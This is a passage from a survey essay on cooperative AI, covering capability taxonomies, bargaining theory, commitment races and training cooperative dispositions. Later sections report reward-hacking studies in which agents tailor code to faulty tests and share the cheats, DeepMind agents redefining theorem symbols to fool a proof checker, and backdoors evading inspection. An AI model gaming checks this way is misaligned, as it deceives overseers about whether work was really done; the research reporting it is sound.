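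However, language models often fail to act on what they understand. Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, gave models scheduling problems in which the participants had different information. Claude worked out every participant's beliefs correctly, but only 67.9 per cent of its plans were the best available given those beliefs. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Arena*, asked people to compare the responses of 15 models in social scenes, and found that the models were much weaker at choosing what to do than at reading the situation. Tewolde and colleagues saw GPT-4o recognise that one option was best whatever the others did, and then choose at random to "stay unpredictable". None of the four parts covers this kind of failure well. One could add a fifth part for turning understanding into action, or treat that skill as ordinary planning, which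 is a general capability.

These experiments also show that researchers can measure some parts separately. In a household task, Yin and colleagues told the models what the other agents believed. One Qwen model's success rate rose from 55 to 75 per cent, which suggests that poor understanding of those beliefs had been limiting it. A smaller Qwen model answered every question about the supplied beliefs correctly but completed only 20 per cent of the tasks, so its failures had another cause.

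Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CooperBench*, did something similar for communication by asking pairs of coding agents to add two compatible features to the same program. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25 per cent of the time, roughly half the rate of a single agent adding both features. Letting the agents exchange messages reduced clashes between their edits but did not raise the pairs' success rate. Commitment is harder to measure. *M3-BENCH* (2026) counts how often agents make promises, but a high count does not mean the promises are credible.

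### Rival lists

If the four parts were natural divisions, researchers who started elsewhere should arrive at similar ones. They agree on understanding and on little else.

Khatua and colleagues started from failures, which they traced to bad messages, broken commitments and wrong expectations about the partner. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework, starts from research on human cognition. It divides intelligence into ten faculties, including social cognition, which it divides into reading social cues, reasoning about others' mental states, and social skills. *NICE*, by a team of psychologists and engineers, starts from interviews and theories of social intelligence. Sixteen experts then rated each proposed component for necessity, relevance and distinctness.

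| | Understanding | Communication | Commitment | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafoe and colleagues | Beliefs, preferences, behaviour | Includes negotiation | Credible promises and threats | Rules of a population |
| Khatua and colleagues | Expectations about a partner | Clear, timely messages | Doing what one said | No entry |
| Burnell and colleagues | Social cues, mental states | Negotiation and persuasion are social skills; language is elsewhere | No entry | Norms the agent follows |
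| *NICE* | Perception and insight | One of 11 dimensions | No separate dimension | Norms the agent knows |

The sharpest disagreement is over commitment. Dafoe and colleagues treat it as a solution for agents that would gain by breaking their word. The coding agents in *CooperBench* had compatible tasks and little to gain by breaking agreements, but they ignored agreed plans anyway. This is closer to unreliability, and a contract that removed the incentive to cheat would not fix it. Burnell and colleagues leave out commitment but include deception as a social skill, noting that it could be harmful. They also define cooperation as working towards *common* goals and negotiation as working with others when goals conflict, which splits mixed-motive situations between two skills.

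The lists differ partly because each group wanted one for a different purpose. For example, a list for coding agents that share one program has little reason to include courts. Agreement among experts also doesn't show that a list divides the capabilities correctly, because a distinction that psychologists find clear may not match how abilities divide inside a language model.

### Which agent cooperates better?

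If Ash's agent is better at understanding and Birch's is better at commitment, a list of separate capabilities doesn't determine which is the better cooperator. Two agents can be ranked this way only when one is at least as good as the other on every capability. A firm that has to buy one agent may find this unhelpful.

Defenders of the list can reply that an overall ranking might mislead the firm. In *CoopEval*, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning had the lowest average payoff of the six models when players changed partners and saw one another's records, and the highest when they could sign contracts. The margins of error are wide for the games with records, but a buyer would want to know about such a reversal. Tewolde and colleagues also point out that any ranking would depend on the co-players. The firm would learn more from a profile of each agent's strengths and a description of the street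 where it will work.

Burnell and colleagues recommend profiles for intelligence in general, reporting for each faculty the percentage of people that a system outperforms. This gives the faculties a common unit without adding them up. The co-authors include Dafoe and also Legg, who devised a formula with Hutter that reduces intelligence to one number. By contrast, *NICE* adds up its dimensions, using weights from experts, who gave social understanding 22 per cent and managing relationships 5. The five models it tests rank in the same order with or without the weights, so disagreement about weights does not always affect the ranking.

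Another reply is that researchers need targets more than rankings. A developer who learns that an agent breaks its promises knows what to work on, whereas a drop in an overall score from 0.6 to 0.5 doesn't identify the problem. This reply assumes that developers can train the parts separately. Results from *NICE* hint that they can. The two models with the best overall scores did worst on communication, and the model that did best on communication came last overall. But this comparison covers only five models and 12 questions on communication. A direct test would train an agent on one part and check whether the others improved, which none of these studies did. If teaching an agent to keep its promises also made it better at understanding and communicating, developers would have less reason to treat the parts as separate targets.

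## The view that general intelligence brings cooperation with it

If AI systems acquired these skills anyway as they became generally more capable, developers would have little reason to train them. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*, Dafoe describes the extreme form of this idea, the *super-cooperative AGI hypothesis*, in which cooperative competence will "scale to sort of infinity" as AI approaches AGI, so that AI systems can solve the world's coordination problems among themselves. If this is true, he says, we can concentrate on making AGI safe and aligned and let it solve the rest.

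Dafoe states the hypothesis to test it, but he thinks many people start out believing something like it. The computer engineer Wei Dai, in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, expects AIs to coordinate "much more easily (i.e., at lower cost and greater scale)" than humans can. This claim is weaker than the hypothesis, because AIs could coordinate far better than people and still sometimes fail disastrously. Dafoe thinks AIs may be worse at cooperating with one another than people are.

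### Why fighting is a waste

The theoretical case for the hypothesis starts from the puzzle of why wars happen. Fighting destroys things the two sides could have shared, so there is usually some division both would have preferred to war. Powell (2006) calls this the inefficiency puzzle, and the political scientist James Fearon wrote the standard treatment of it.

Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and the war costs each side 10. Each can expect 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 from fighting, so both would be better off agreeing to any split that gives A between 40 and 60.

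*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the general formula. If the prize is worth 1, A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would cost the two sides *c*A and *c*B, then both prefer peace whenever A's share is between *p* − *c*A and *p* + *c*B. This interval, which Fearon calls the *bargaining range*, is as wide as the total cost of the war. An unequal balance of power shifts the range but doesn't eliminate it. If A would win nine times out of ten and war would cost each side 0.1, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.

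The result depends on three assumptions. There must be one true probability that A would win, even if neither side knows it. Neither side may prefer an even chance of winning the whole prize to a guaranteed half of it. The sides must also be able to divide the prize finely. Fearon considers none of these very demanding. When a prize is hard to divide, states can pay each other to make up the difference, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France. Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

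The sides still have to find a deal in the range and keep to it. Fearon argues that rational states fail to do so mainly because they have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it, or because they cannot commit to honouring the deal. The super-cooperative hypothesis is therefore true only if highly capable AIs have goals that leave room for a deal and overcome both obstacles.

### What machines could do that people cannot

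People cannot prove what they will do tomorrow. A program's behaviour depends on its code, so two programs that can read each other's code could each base its choice on what it reads.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma over lingering in the loading bay, the two firms can cooperate without goodwill, even if their vans meet only once. Ash can run a program that leaves promptly if Birch's program is identical to it and lingers otherwise. If Birch runs the same program, both vans leave promptly and each firm gets 1. Neither firm can gain by switching, because its van would then meet one that lingers, and it would get at most 0. The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz named such an arrangement a *program equilibrium* in 2004.

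This version is brittle, since two programs that differ by a comma will both linger. A program could instead simulate the other one and copy whatever it does, but two such programs would simulate each other for ever. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist, proposed a program that leaves promptly without simulating, say, 5 per cent of the time, and otherwise simulates and copies. When two of these programs meet, each layer of simulation has a 5 per cent chance of ending the chain, so it stops after 20 layers on average and both vans leave promptly. A program that always lingers gets 1.5 against this one only 5 per cent of the time, an average of 0.075.

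AIs might also merge. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compares them with two companies that want to work together. If the companies trade, they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because one side knows something the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but find it harder to keep everyone in the larger company working towards its goals. Dai suggests merging could be much more attractive to AIs, which could create a third AI to take over from them.

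The new AI might maximise *w* × (Ash's payoff) + (1 − *w*) × (Birch's payoff). If *w* is one half, it would have both vans leave promptly, which scores 1, compared with 0.5 if one van lingers and 0 if both do. The two agents could build it at a site they both monitor and transfer their resources in small steps, so that neither gains much by cheating at any one step.

Merging helps with enforcement, but the AIs would still have to agree on *w*, which is the same bargaining problem as choosing a split between 40 and 60. It would also suit the couriers' agents less well than AIs that answer to nobody, because Ash might not want a program that works half for Birch controlling its vans.

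### Secrets and inspections

According to the objection from private information, capable agents may not know enough to find the deal. Suppose that war would cost B either 10 or 40, with equal probability, and only B knows which. If the cost is 10, B will refuse any share below 40. If it is 40, B will accept anything above 10. A can make one final offer. Offering B 40 guarantees peace and leaves A with 60. Offering just over 10 gives A almost 90 if B accepts and a war worth 40 to A if B refuses, which averages about 65. A therefore makes the low offer, and the two states go to war half the time even though both are rational.

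Asking B would not help, because B would say its cost was 10 in either case. Greater intelligence might not help either, since it could make A better at guessing B's cost but also make B better at concealing it.

Private information can also concern who would win. If each side puts its own chance of victory above 60 per cent, each expects more than 50 from war, and no split satisfies both. Fearon, following the economist John Harsanyi, holds that fully rational agents with the same information would reach the same estimate, so they can disagree like this only if they know different things. In *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein thinks such failures are especially likely between AIs and people, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure. He adds that AIs and people analyse information differently, which suggests they might disagree even after sharing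 everything they know.

A defender of the hypothesis can reply that AIs could let each other inspect their inner workings. If B could prove what war would cost it, it would do so whenever the cost was 10, because A would then offer it 40. If B gave no proof, A could infer that the cost was 40. Either way, A would know what to offer, and there would be no war.

Dafoe responds by asking, "why would one bargainer allow the other to read its neurons?" In the example, B could have a good reason to refuse. Suppose war would cost B 10, but the inspection needed to prove this would also expose its defence plans and cut its chance of winning from 50 to 20 per cent. B could then expect only 20 − 10 = 10 from war, and A would need to offer it only slightly more than that. B does better to refuse the inspection and fight, with an expected gain of 50 − 10 = 40.

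In a later paper, *fighting rather than bargaining*, Fearon considers parties that cannot commit to keeping an offer open once the other side is willing to accept it. Accepting may then also reveal that a party would have settled for less, and a long period of fighting without serious offers can become the best option.

The natural remedy is to reveal only the cost of war. For example, both AIs might submit their records to a program they have both checked, which reports one number and deletes everything else. They could also agree in advance how that number would affect the split. This would address B's worry about its defence plans if the program can reliably extract the relevant fact from an AI.

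Dafoe doubts that anyone could count on this. People can read one another fairly well because they share a biology and much of their culture, and a democracy that bargains with another can read its newspapers. But an AI might contain a *backdoor*, a hidden feature that reverses its goals in particular circumstances. He thinks a backdoor could be subtle enough to escape inspection while changing the meaning of everything else the inspectors read, so being able to look at an agent's code would not be enough to know what the agent will do.

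Program equilibrium relies on the same assumption. The programs in the proofs are short enough to compare line by line or to run inside one another, whereas simulating a large neural network through 20 levels of nesting would take a lot of computation. Ash's agent would also need evidence that the code it had read was the code controlling Birch's van. Building a new agent together would help with this last problem because both sides could watch the construction.

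### Commitments made too late or too early

Even if both sides know everything, they may be unable to hold each other to a deal. Suppose the territory yields 100 a year for ten years, and a war in any year would permanently decide who owns it and cost each side 10. Each side has an even chance of winning this year, but from next year B would have a 90 per cent chance. An equal split would give each side 500 over the ten years. War now would give each an expected 0.5 × 1,000 − 10 = 490, so both prefer the split.

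But next year, B can expect 0.9 × 900 − 10 = 800 from war, compared with 450 from keeping to the split. If nothing binds B to its promise, A can expect at most 100 in total from the last nine years. Even if B gives up the whole first year's yield, A gets at most 200 by staying at peace, so it attacks now. Fearon argues that the inability to commit causes preventive wars like this one, and that a shift in power alone would not.

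An AI that could lock a promise into its own code might avoid such a war. But this ability creates a new problem, which *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) explains with the game of Chicken. A driver can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel, but if both drivers do this before seeing what the other has done, they crash.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI risk, considers agents that choose purely by the consequences of their actions. Such an agent will give in to another agent's commitment once it learns of it, so others gain by committing first. What each agent has learned about the other when it commits matters more than the clock time. Each therefore has a reason to commit early, when it has thought least about the matter. Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that each alter themselves to punish anyone who demands too much. Because they have slightly different ideas of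 what is too much, they are locked into all-out war when they meet years later. If A has bound itself to take no less than 55 and B no less than 52, the bargaining range still runs from 40 to 60, but they cannot agree on any deal within it.

In reply to the objection that a highly intelligent agent would foresee this, Kokotajlo argues that agents would benefit collectively from thinking longer before they commit, but that each benefits individually from committing sooner. He adds that AIs could make devastating commitments more easily than people can, by changing their code. He accepts that capable AIs can make commitments, but denies that they will learn to make them wisely before they start.

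*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025 about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that agents don't need to hurry to commit. An agent can think for as long as it likes, provided that it doesn't simulate the other side before it commits. Careful agents would then make demands that overlap only slightly, and they could limit the damage by making their punishments proportionate. In the post's example, two agents each demand 51 per cent of a pie, and the proposed punishment rule leaves each with 47 per cent. Larger mistakes lead to much larger losses under this rule. If both demanded 60 per cent, each would be left with 20.

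The author soon found a potentially fatal flaw. An agent might do better by making an exception and giving in to anyone who issued an ultimatum without knowing about the exception. If agents reason this way, those that commit stubbornly and in ignorance can win, so agents again have a reason to race to commit first. The author now claims only that the solution would stop a small overlap from escalating into disaster.

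One commenter on the post suggests making greedy demands unprofitable. Suppose that war is worth 40 to each side, A considers 50 fair, and B insists on 58. A can agree 55 per cent of the time and otherwise fight. B then gets an average of 0.55 × 58 + 0.45 × 40, which is just under 50, so B would have done at least as well by asking for 50. A loses little by this policy, because accepting B's demand would give it only 42. The policy deters an opponent that works it out before choosing a demand. A still fights 45 per cent of the time against an opponent that has already committed itself to 58 or sincerely believes that 58 is fair.

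### Agents with no deal to find

All these arguments assume that the bargaining range exists. Dafoe suggests that AIs might have goals very different from people's. For example, most people would refuse a bet equally likely to double their company's value or wipe it out, but an AI whose satisfaction rose in proportion to its wealth would be indifferent to it.

That example weakens Fearon's argument less than it seems to. The range from 40 to 60 already assumes that neither side minds risk, and risk aversion would widen it. The AI in Dafoe's example might still be hard for others to predict, especially if they expect it to be cautious, but this is another problem of information.

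An agent that likes risk could close the range. Suppose that each side values a share of the territory by its square, so that half is worth a quarter as much as the whole, and that each side loses a tenth of the whole's value by fighting. War is then worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each side, so neither would accept a share smaller than the square root of 0.4, or about 63 per cent. No split can give both of them that much. But if they can commit to the result, they could toss a coin for the whole territory. The toss is worth 0.5 to each side, so both would prefer it to war.

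Bargaining is harder between spiteful agents. If each side cares more about a point the other loses than about a point it gains itself, no split of the territory and no lottery over it is better for both than a war in which each loses 10 points. Even if such agents were very good at finding joint gains, there would be none for them to find.

In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni organise the objections around two possibilities. AGIs will end up in conflict only if no outcome is preferred by all of them to fighting, as with spite, or if they are capable enough to fight but not to avoid it. They accept that credible commitments and disclosing private information could prevent some conflicts, but not those due to miscoordination or to preferences for conflict.

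Highly intelligent agents may still miscoordinate, because nothing guarantees that agents meeting for the first time will predict one another well enough to reach an equilibrium. Each could act sensibly on its own expectations and still end up in conflict with the other, like the two AGIs with different ideas of what is too much. DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Sufficient Conditions for Cooperation Between Rational Agents*, point out that the well-studied causes of conflict all operate within an equilibrium, so they are not a complete list.

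Clifton and colleagues also see obstacles to the remedies. Credible commitment and disclosure may face fundamental computational limits. If several AI systems are gaining power at the same time, adopting tools for cooperation early may be risky for any of them. Clifton and colleagues think people who disagree about this are probably disputing how likely and how large such conflicts would be, not whether they are possible.

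The outcome then depends heavily on the order in which an AI gains its abilities. Before the AI is capable enough to recognise the mistake, it might bind itself to a bad bargaining policy, or its developers might give it a design that cannot make credible promises. If the commitment or design cannot be reversed, greater intelligence later would not help.

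## The view that what systems want matters more than what they can do

Greater intelligence would not help two spiteful agents cooperate, because no deal would satisfy them both. Developers might therefore do better to work first on AI systems' goals and treat cooperative skill as secondary. They could align each system with its principal and leave the principals to decide when to cooperate. Or they could train systems to have cooperative dispositions, such as fairness, honesty and a lack of spite.

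### Leaving cooperation to the principals

Suppose each courier firm's agent does exactly what its firm wants. If the firms want their vans to stop colliding, they can tell the agents to agree on a rota, or they can sign a contract with each other. If the agents are bad at cooperating, the firms can ask them to help design agents that cooperate better.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a similar case in a comment on AI researcher Andrew Critch's post *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020). Christiano expects methods that align a system with one person to work for an organisation too, so firms and governments could use aligned AI much as they use staff. Systems that represent individuals could also take part in markets and democracies, or help people negotiate agreements.

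Dafoe and colleagues reply that alignment solves only the "vertical" problem between Ash and its own agent. If alignment succeeds, Ash and its agent have purely common interests, which is a special case among cooperation problems. If it fails, researchers turn to methods of control that make Ash's preferences prevail anyway. Neither approach solves the "horizontal" problem between the two firms. Dafoe and colleagues therefore think alignment researchers pay too little attention to bargaining, credible communication, trust and commitment.

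In the Prisoner's Dilemma over lingering in the bay, perfect alignment gives each agent exactly its firm's payoffs, so each still gains half a point by lingering. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) saw the same thing happen in training in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. They used standard reinforcement learning to train several language models in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and two games about dividing items, rewarding each agent only for its own payoff. The models started out inclined to cooperate, but their average rewards fell to the level of greedy play in all three games. Each had learned to pursue its own payoff against another doing the same, though nobody had trained them to be greedy.

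Those agents had no principals who could step in and sign a contract. Critch doubts that principals will be able to step in when it matters. He argues that "single/single" alignment, between one person and one system, is not enough to stop AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. Giving everyone a more powerful agent makes everyone more effective but could also hasten a destructive outcome that nobody chose.

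Critch's follow-up post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells a story about such an outcome. Companies adopt software that can do their managers' jobs, and those that don't fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, too fast for regulators to follow. They supply people with cheap goods for a while, but gradually use up the land, water and air that people need. Critch retells the story with engineers replaced before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up, and both versions end the same way. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, so it can be easier to change the whole group's mind than one member's. Similarly, realigning or shutting down a single company's system might achieve little while the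 competition continues.

The systems in this story may not be aligned. An aligned management system would presumably warn its board that the company was helping to destroy the water supply. Critch's side can answer that the board may already have told the system to stop consulting it, because rivals were deciding faster. The boards would then be in a version of the lingering game with more players and much higher stakes. Every board might prefer that all companies slow down, but a company that slowed down alone would lose business.

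Christiano agrees that serious problems would remain after alignment, but asks which of them technical research could address. He suggests improving laws and institutions directly, though he doesn't think computer scientists are best placed to do this. He also suggests making AI better at the tasks most useful for guiding society. His dispute with Critch is therefore mostly about what AI researchers should work on. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher in the discussion, thinks the choice depends on whether it is harder to align single systems or to align AI with society as a whole, which of the two would happen anyway, and whether one has to come first. She adds that if single systems are badly aligned, it might be better for them to be bad at coordinating.

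Critch also wants more than skilful cooperators. He scored research areas out of ten for how much they help to prevent such disasters, and gave multi-agent reinforcement learning 2, partly because machines that cooperate easily might shut people out. Computational social choice, which studies ways to combine many people's preferences, got 7. Preference learning, which teaches a system what a person wants, got 1. In his reply to Christiano, Critch argued that developers should build systems that fit into society from the start by being transparent and visibly beneficial and fair. Loyal systems might later remake themselves this way for their users' sake, but he would rather not rely on that.

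### Training for cooperation directly

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, suggested a way to make AI systems cooperative in his Alignment Newsletter in 2021. Dafoe and colleagues favoured training agents together by reinforcement learning. Shah thought it might be better to take a language model already trained on a large body of text and fine-tune it, or train it further, "to be cooperative using human judgments". People might, for example, compare two replies to an offer and mark the more cooperative one, and training would make replies of that kind more likely. Shah was unsure which method would work best.

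In a comment on Critch's post, Shah described the general method for meeting a demand that AI systems have a property, such as fairness, that is too vague to program. Researchers work out which behaviour has the property, turn those judgements into a training signal, and check that the behaviour persists in situations unlike those in training.

Companies now train for dispositions of this kind. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. When Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other party, but not represent that party's interests. It should be courteous to other AI agents as long as they are courteous too, and may treat them with suspicion if they act with ill intent.

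A simple model of kindness shows that these conditions matter. Suppose Ash's agent values each of Birch's points at *a* times one of Ash's. If Birch leaves the bay promptly, leaving promptly is worth 1 + *a* to Ash's agent and lingering is worth 1.5 − 0.5*a*, so leaving promptly is at least as good when *a* is one third or more. If Birch lingers, leaving promptly is worth −0.5 + 1.5*a* and lingering is worth 0, so the threshold is again one third. Two agents that value each other's points this much escape the dilemma without a contract, memory or bargaining skill. But such an agent will also leave promptly when the other van always lingers, and its firm will lose half a point each time.

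### Exploitable kindness

How much an agent loses in this way depends on how it responds to bad treatment. Suppose two agents play ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that always cooperates gets nothing against one that always defects, and the defector gets 50. An agent that plays tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other's last move, loses only the first round and ends with 9 points to the defector's 14. Two tit-for-tat players get 30 each.

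Two agents that always cooperate also get 30 each, so a test with only friendly partners would not show which agents are exploitable and which are guarded. Unconditional cooperation can also hurt others by rewarding exploitation. A defector gets 50 from each unconditional cooperator and 14 from each tit-for-tat player. If at least about 45 per cent of its partners are unconditional cooperators, it averages more than the 30 it could get by cooperating.

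The Cooperative AI Foundation asks researchers to take exploitability into account for this reason. It wants dispositions that lead to mutually beneficial outcomes even when some agents try to exploit others, and it doubts that anyone would deploy an agent that always cooperates. Its examples of relevant dispositions include vengefulness, spite, seeking influence over other agents and valuing a particular idea of fairness. It notes that some dispositions, such as punitiveness, can promote cooperation or conflict, depending on context.

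Accidents show how punitiveness can do both. The last column below gives the scores when two agents follow the same rule but one defects by mistake in the second round.

| Rule | Score against a constant defector | Scores after one mistake (the agent that made it first) |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 to 50 | 32, 27 |
| Defect after two defections in a row | 8 to 18 | 32, 27 |
| Tit-for-tat | 9 to 14 | 28, 23 |
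| Defect for ever after one defection | 9 to 14 | 15, 15 |

The two harshest rules, tit-for-tat and the unforgiving rule, protect an agent equally well against a constant defector. But after a mistake, two tit-for-tat players take turns punishing each other, and two unforgiving players stop cooperating for good. A rule that waits for a second defection before punishing scores only one point less against the constant defector and avoids most of the losses that would follow a mistake. A cleverer opponent could exploit that patience by defecting every other round, so how punitive a rule should be depends on how common mistakes and exploiters are.

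Piche and colleagues call an agent robust against exploitation if it stops cooperating when it has evidence that the other agent is uncooperative. OpenAI's model GPT-OSS-120B, set to think only briefly, failed this test, and the greedy agents from the researchers' training runs exploited it. The researchers then tried a training method called Advantage Alignment, which reinforces actions that help the other player when the agent has recently done better than expected and discourages them when it has done worse. Agents trained this way cooperated with cooperators and punished greedy players. When Piche and colleagues froze one of these agents and trained a self-interested opponent against it, the opponent learned to cooperate.

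This is good evidence that developers can train conditional cooperation directly, at least in two-player games. But the cooperation may not last. In the same experiments, ordinary training for individual reward removed the cooperative habits the models had started with, and a firm that bought an agent might train it the same way. The foundation therefore wants research on whether cooperative dispositions survive further training.

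Other tests differ on how much existing models reciprocate. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) entered models in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against 240 classical strategies and found them nice, generous and ready to retaliate. *SODE* (2026) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, adjusted to their partner's strategy, while models trained mainly to follow instructions hardly did. Encouraging a reasoning model to consider the long term raised its sensitivity to the partner's strategy from 0.53 to 0.80, but had little effect on the instruction-following models. Conditional cooperation may therefore depend partly on capability, since an agent has to notice what its partner is doing and work out how to respond.

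### Conduct alone and in a group

Even a well-trained disposition may lead to different behavior in different settings. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, compared how agents behave alone and in groups, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct program would fail. The agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the test and to report any task they could not complete. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it passed the faulty test by tailoring its code to it. This is a form of *reward hacking*, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

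Most of the experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna. Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of their members' submissions, which marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Testing agents alone would have given a developer almost no warning of this.

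Working with other agents was not the only cause of cheating. A third of the team agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when the record was empty and the sentence was left out. The behavior of lone agents was also unstable, since one sentence could change it this much.

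Showing lone agents a working cheat raised the number that cheated only from 4 to 12 out of 60, which suggests that the record did more than teach willing agents how to cheat. Approval also mattered. When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying of the same code fell from 96 to 68 per cent. But disapproval gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

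The effect lasted within a conversation. Agents were given a new problem and an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39 per cent. Honest teammates could help if they spoke up early. After a warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent copied one already accepted in the record.

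Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, so a disposition can withstand this kind of pressure. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, because another study found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The experiments were also narrow, since every task was a programming problem and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Cheating on a test also differs from refusing a joint gain, so the results bear more directly on training for honesty than on training for fairness or against spite.

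A supporter of the dispositional view can accept all of this. A tendency to cheat when cheating seems to be accepted is also a disposition, and testing the agent alone was the wrong way to look for it. Developers would then have to test agents in groups and choose the groups, much as the designers of a single cooperation score have to choose the co-players.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a team of AI agents that had been told not to cheat while working on mathematical proofs. One of them discovered that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem to make an unproven conjecture trivially true. The automatic checker accepted the result, and such proofs spread to the other agents through the team's shared library. In all, 14 per cent of the agents cheated.

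## What counts as cooperation in biology, economics and AI

The DeepMind agents helped one another get past the checker by sharing bogus proofs through their library. Some people would call that cooperation because the agents were working towards the same score, while others would not because whoever wanted real proofs got nothing. They would be disagreeing about what the word means, and so, in part, are the four views. Biologists, economists and AI researchers each use "cooperation" in more than one sense. Depending on the sense, one may need to know why a behaviour exists, what the agents are trying to do, what effect they have, or what makes them keep an agreement.

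### Elephants, birds and robots

*Social semantics* (West, Griffin and Gardner, 2007) defines a behaviour as cooperation if it benefits another individual and natural selection favours it at least partly because of that benefit. The paper gives the example of an elephant dropping dung, which feeds dung beetles but is not cooperation because elephants would do it even if there were no beetles. Two species of bacteria that live on each other's waste are not cooperating either. But if one of them evolved to make more waste because a well-fed neighbour supplies more food in return, making the extra waste would be cooperation.

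West and colleagues divide cooperation into *mutual benefit*, where both sides gain, and *altruism*, where the actor loses. They measure gains and losses in offspring over a whole lifetime, so an animal that gives something up today and gets it back next month is not an altruist. Tit-for-tat is therefore mutual benefit, although biologists have long called such exchanges "reciprocal altruism".

West and colleagues compare an animal's fitness with what it would have been otherwise, not with its partner's. Suppose one of two animals loses 2 units of fitness producing food worth 6, which they share equally. It gains 1 overall and its idle partner gains 3. Some biologists call this altruism because the worker falls behind its partner. West and colleagues disagree because the worker is still better off than if it had done nothing.

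Natural selection can favour real altruism between relatives, since they tend to carry the same genes. According to *Hamilton's rule*, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, helping spreads if *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* the benefit to the recipient, and *r* their relatedness. Relatedness is 1 for clones, one half for full siblings and 0 for two random members of the population.

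*Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* (Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams, 2014) tested Hamilton's rule on small birds in a valley in Sheffield. When a pair's nest fails late in the spring, one of the pair, usually the male, may help feed another pair's chicks. Each helper added an average of 0.292 sons that survived to breed. The helper's relatedness to the chicks averaged 0.16, which makes the benefit 0.16 × 0.292, or 0.0467. A small improvement in the father's survival raised the benefit to 0.0479. Helping also reduced the helper's chance of surviving the year by 23 percentage points, a loss of 0.0287 in the same units. The benefit was about two thirds larger than the loss.

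The cost term is the weakest part of this calculation. 56 per cent of the helpers survived, compared with 24 per cent of birds that could have helped a relative and didn't. Hatchwell and colleagues think the helpers were healthier to begin with, and estimate that equally healthy birds that did not help survived 79 per cent of the time. If that estimate is wrong, Hamilton's rule may still hold, but the helpers may not be altruists.

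Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, avoided this problem by setting the costs and benefits themselves. They simulated groups of eight small robots that pushed food to a white wall. A robot could keep the reward for an item or give it to the other seven. Its behaviour depended on 33 numbers that served as its genes, and robots that collected more reward passed on more copies of these genes. After 500 generations, sharing was common wherever *r* was greater than *c*/*b* and rare wherever it was smaller. These robots were altruists in the biological sense, although they had no memory and only a handful of artificial neurons.

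Other biologists define cooperation by goals instead of history. *Connecting and integrating cooperation within and between species* (2024) gives a second definition, in which two or more individuals act to achieve a shared goal. In one common test, two animals must pull a pair of ropes at the same time to get food. As *Evidence for socially influenced and potentially actively coordinated cooperation by bumblebees* (2024) explains, researchers then check whether an animal waits for a late partner or goes to fetch one.

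### Contracts, coins and cartels

In *cooperative game theory*, "cooperative" describes the model rather than the players' behaviour. *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), a background paper for that year's economics Nobel, explains that the theory starts from the binding agreements players could make. Noncooperative theory starts from what each player can do. Suppose that two firms, Ash and Birch, could save £100 a day by sharing a warehouse, while alone Ash could save £20 a day and Birch nothing. Two standard solutions, the Nash bargaining solution and the Shapley value, both split the extra £80 equally, giving Ash £60 and Birch £40. Because agreements are binding in the model, neither solution depends on whether Birch would choose to keep its word.

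The distinction between cooperative and noncooperative game theory has blurred. *Sixty-Seven Years of the Nash Program* (Serrano, 2020) surveys work that derives cooperative solutions from the moves of self-interested bargainers, and notes that noncooperative models now include binding agreements too. The contracts that language models could sign in *CoopEval* are an example.

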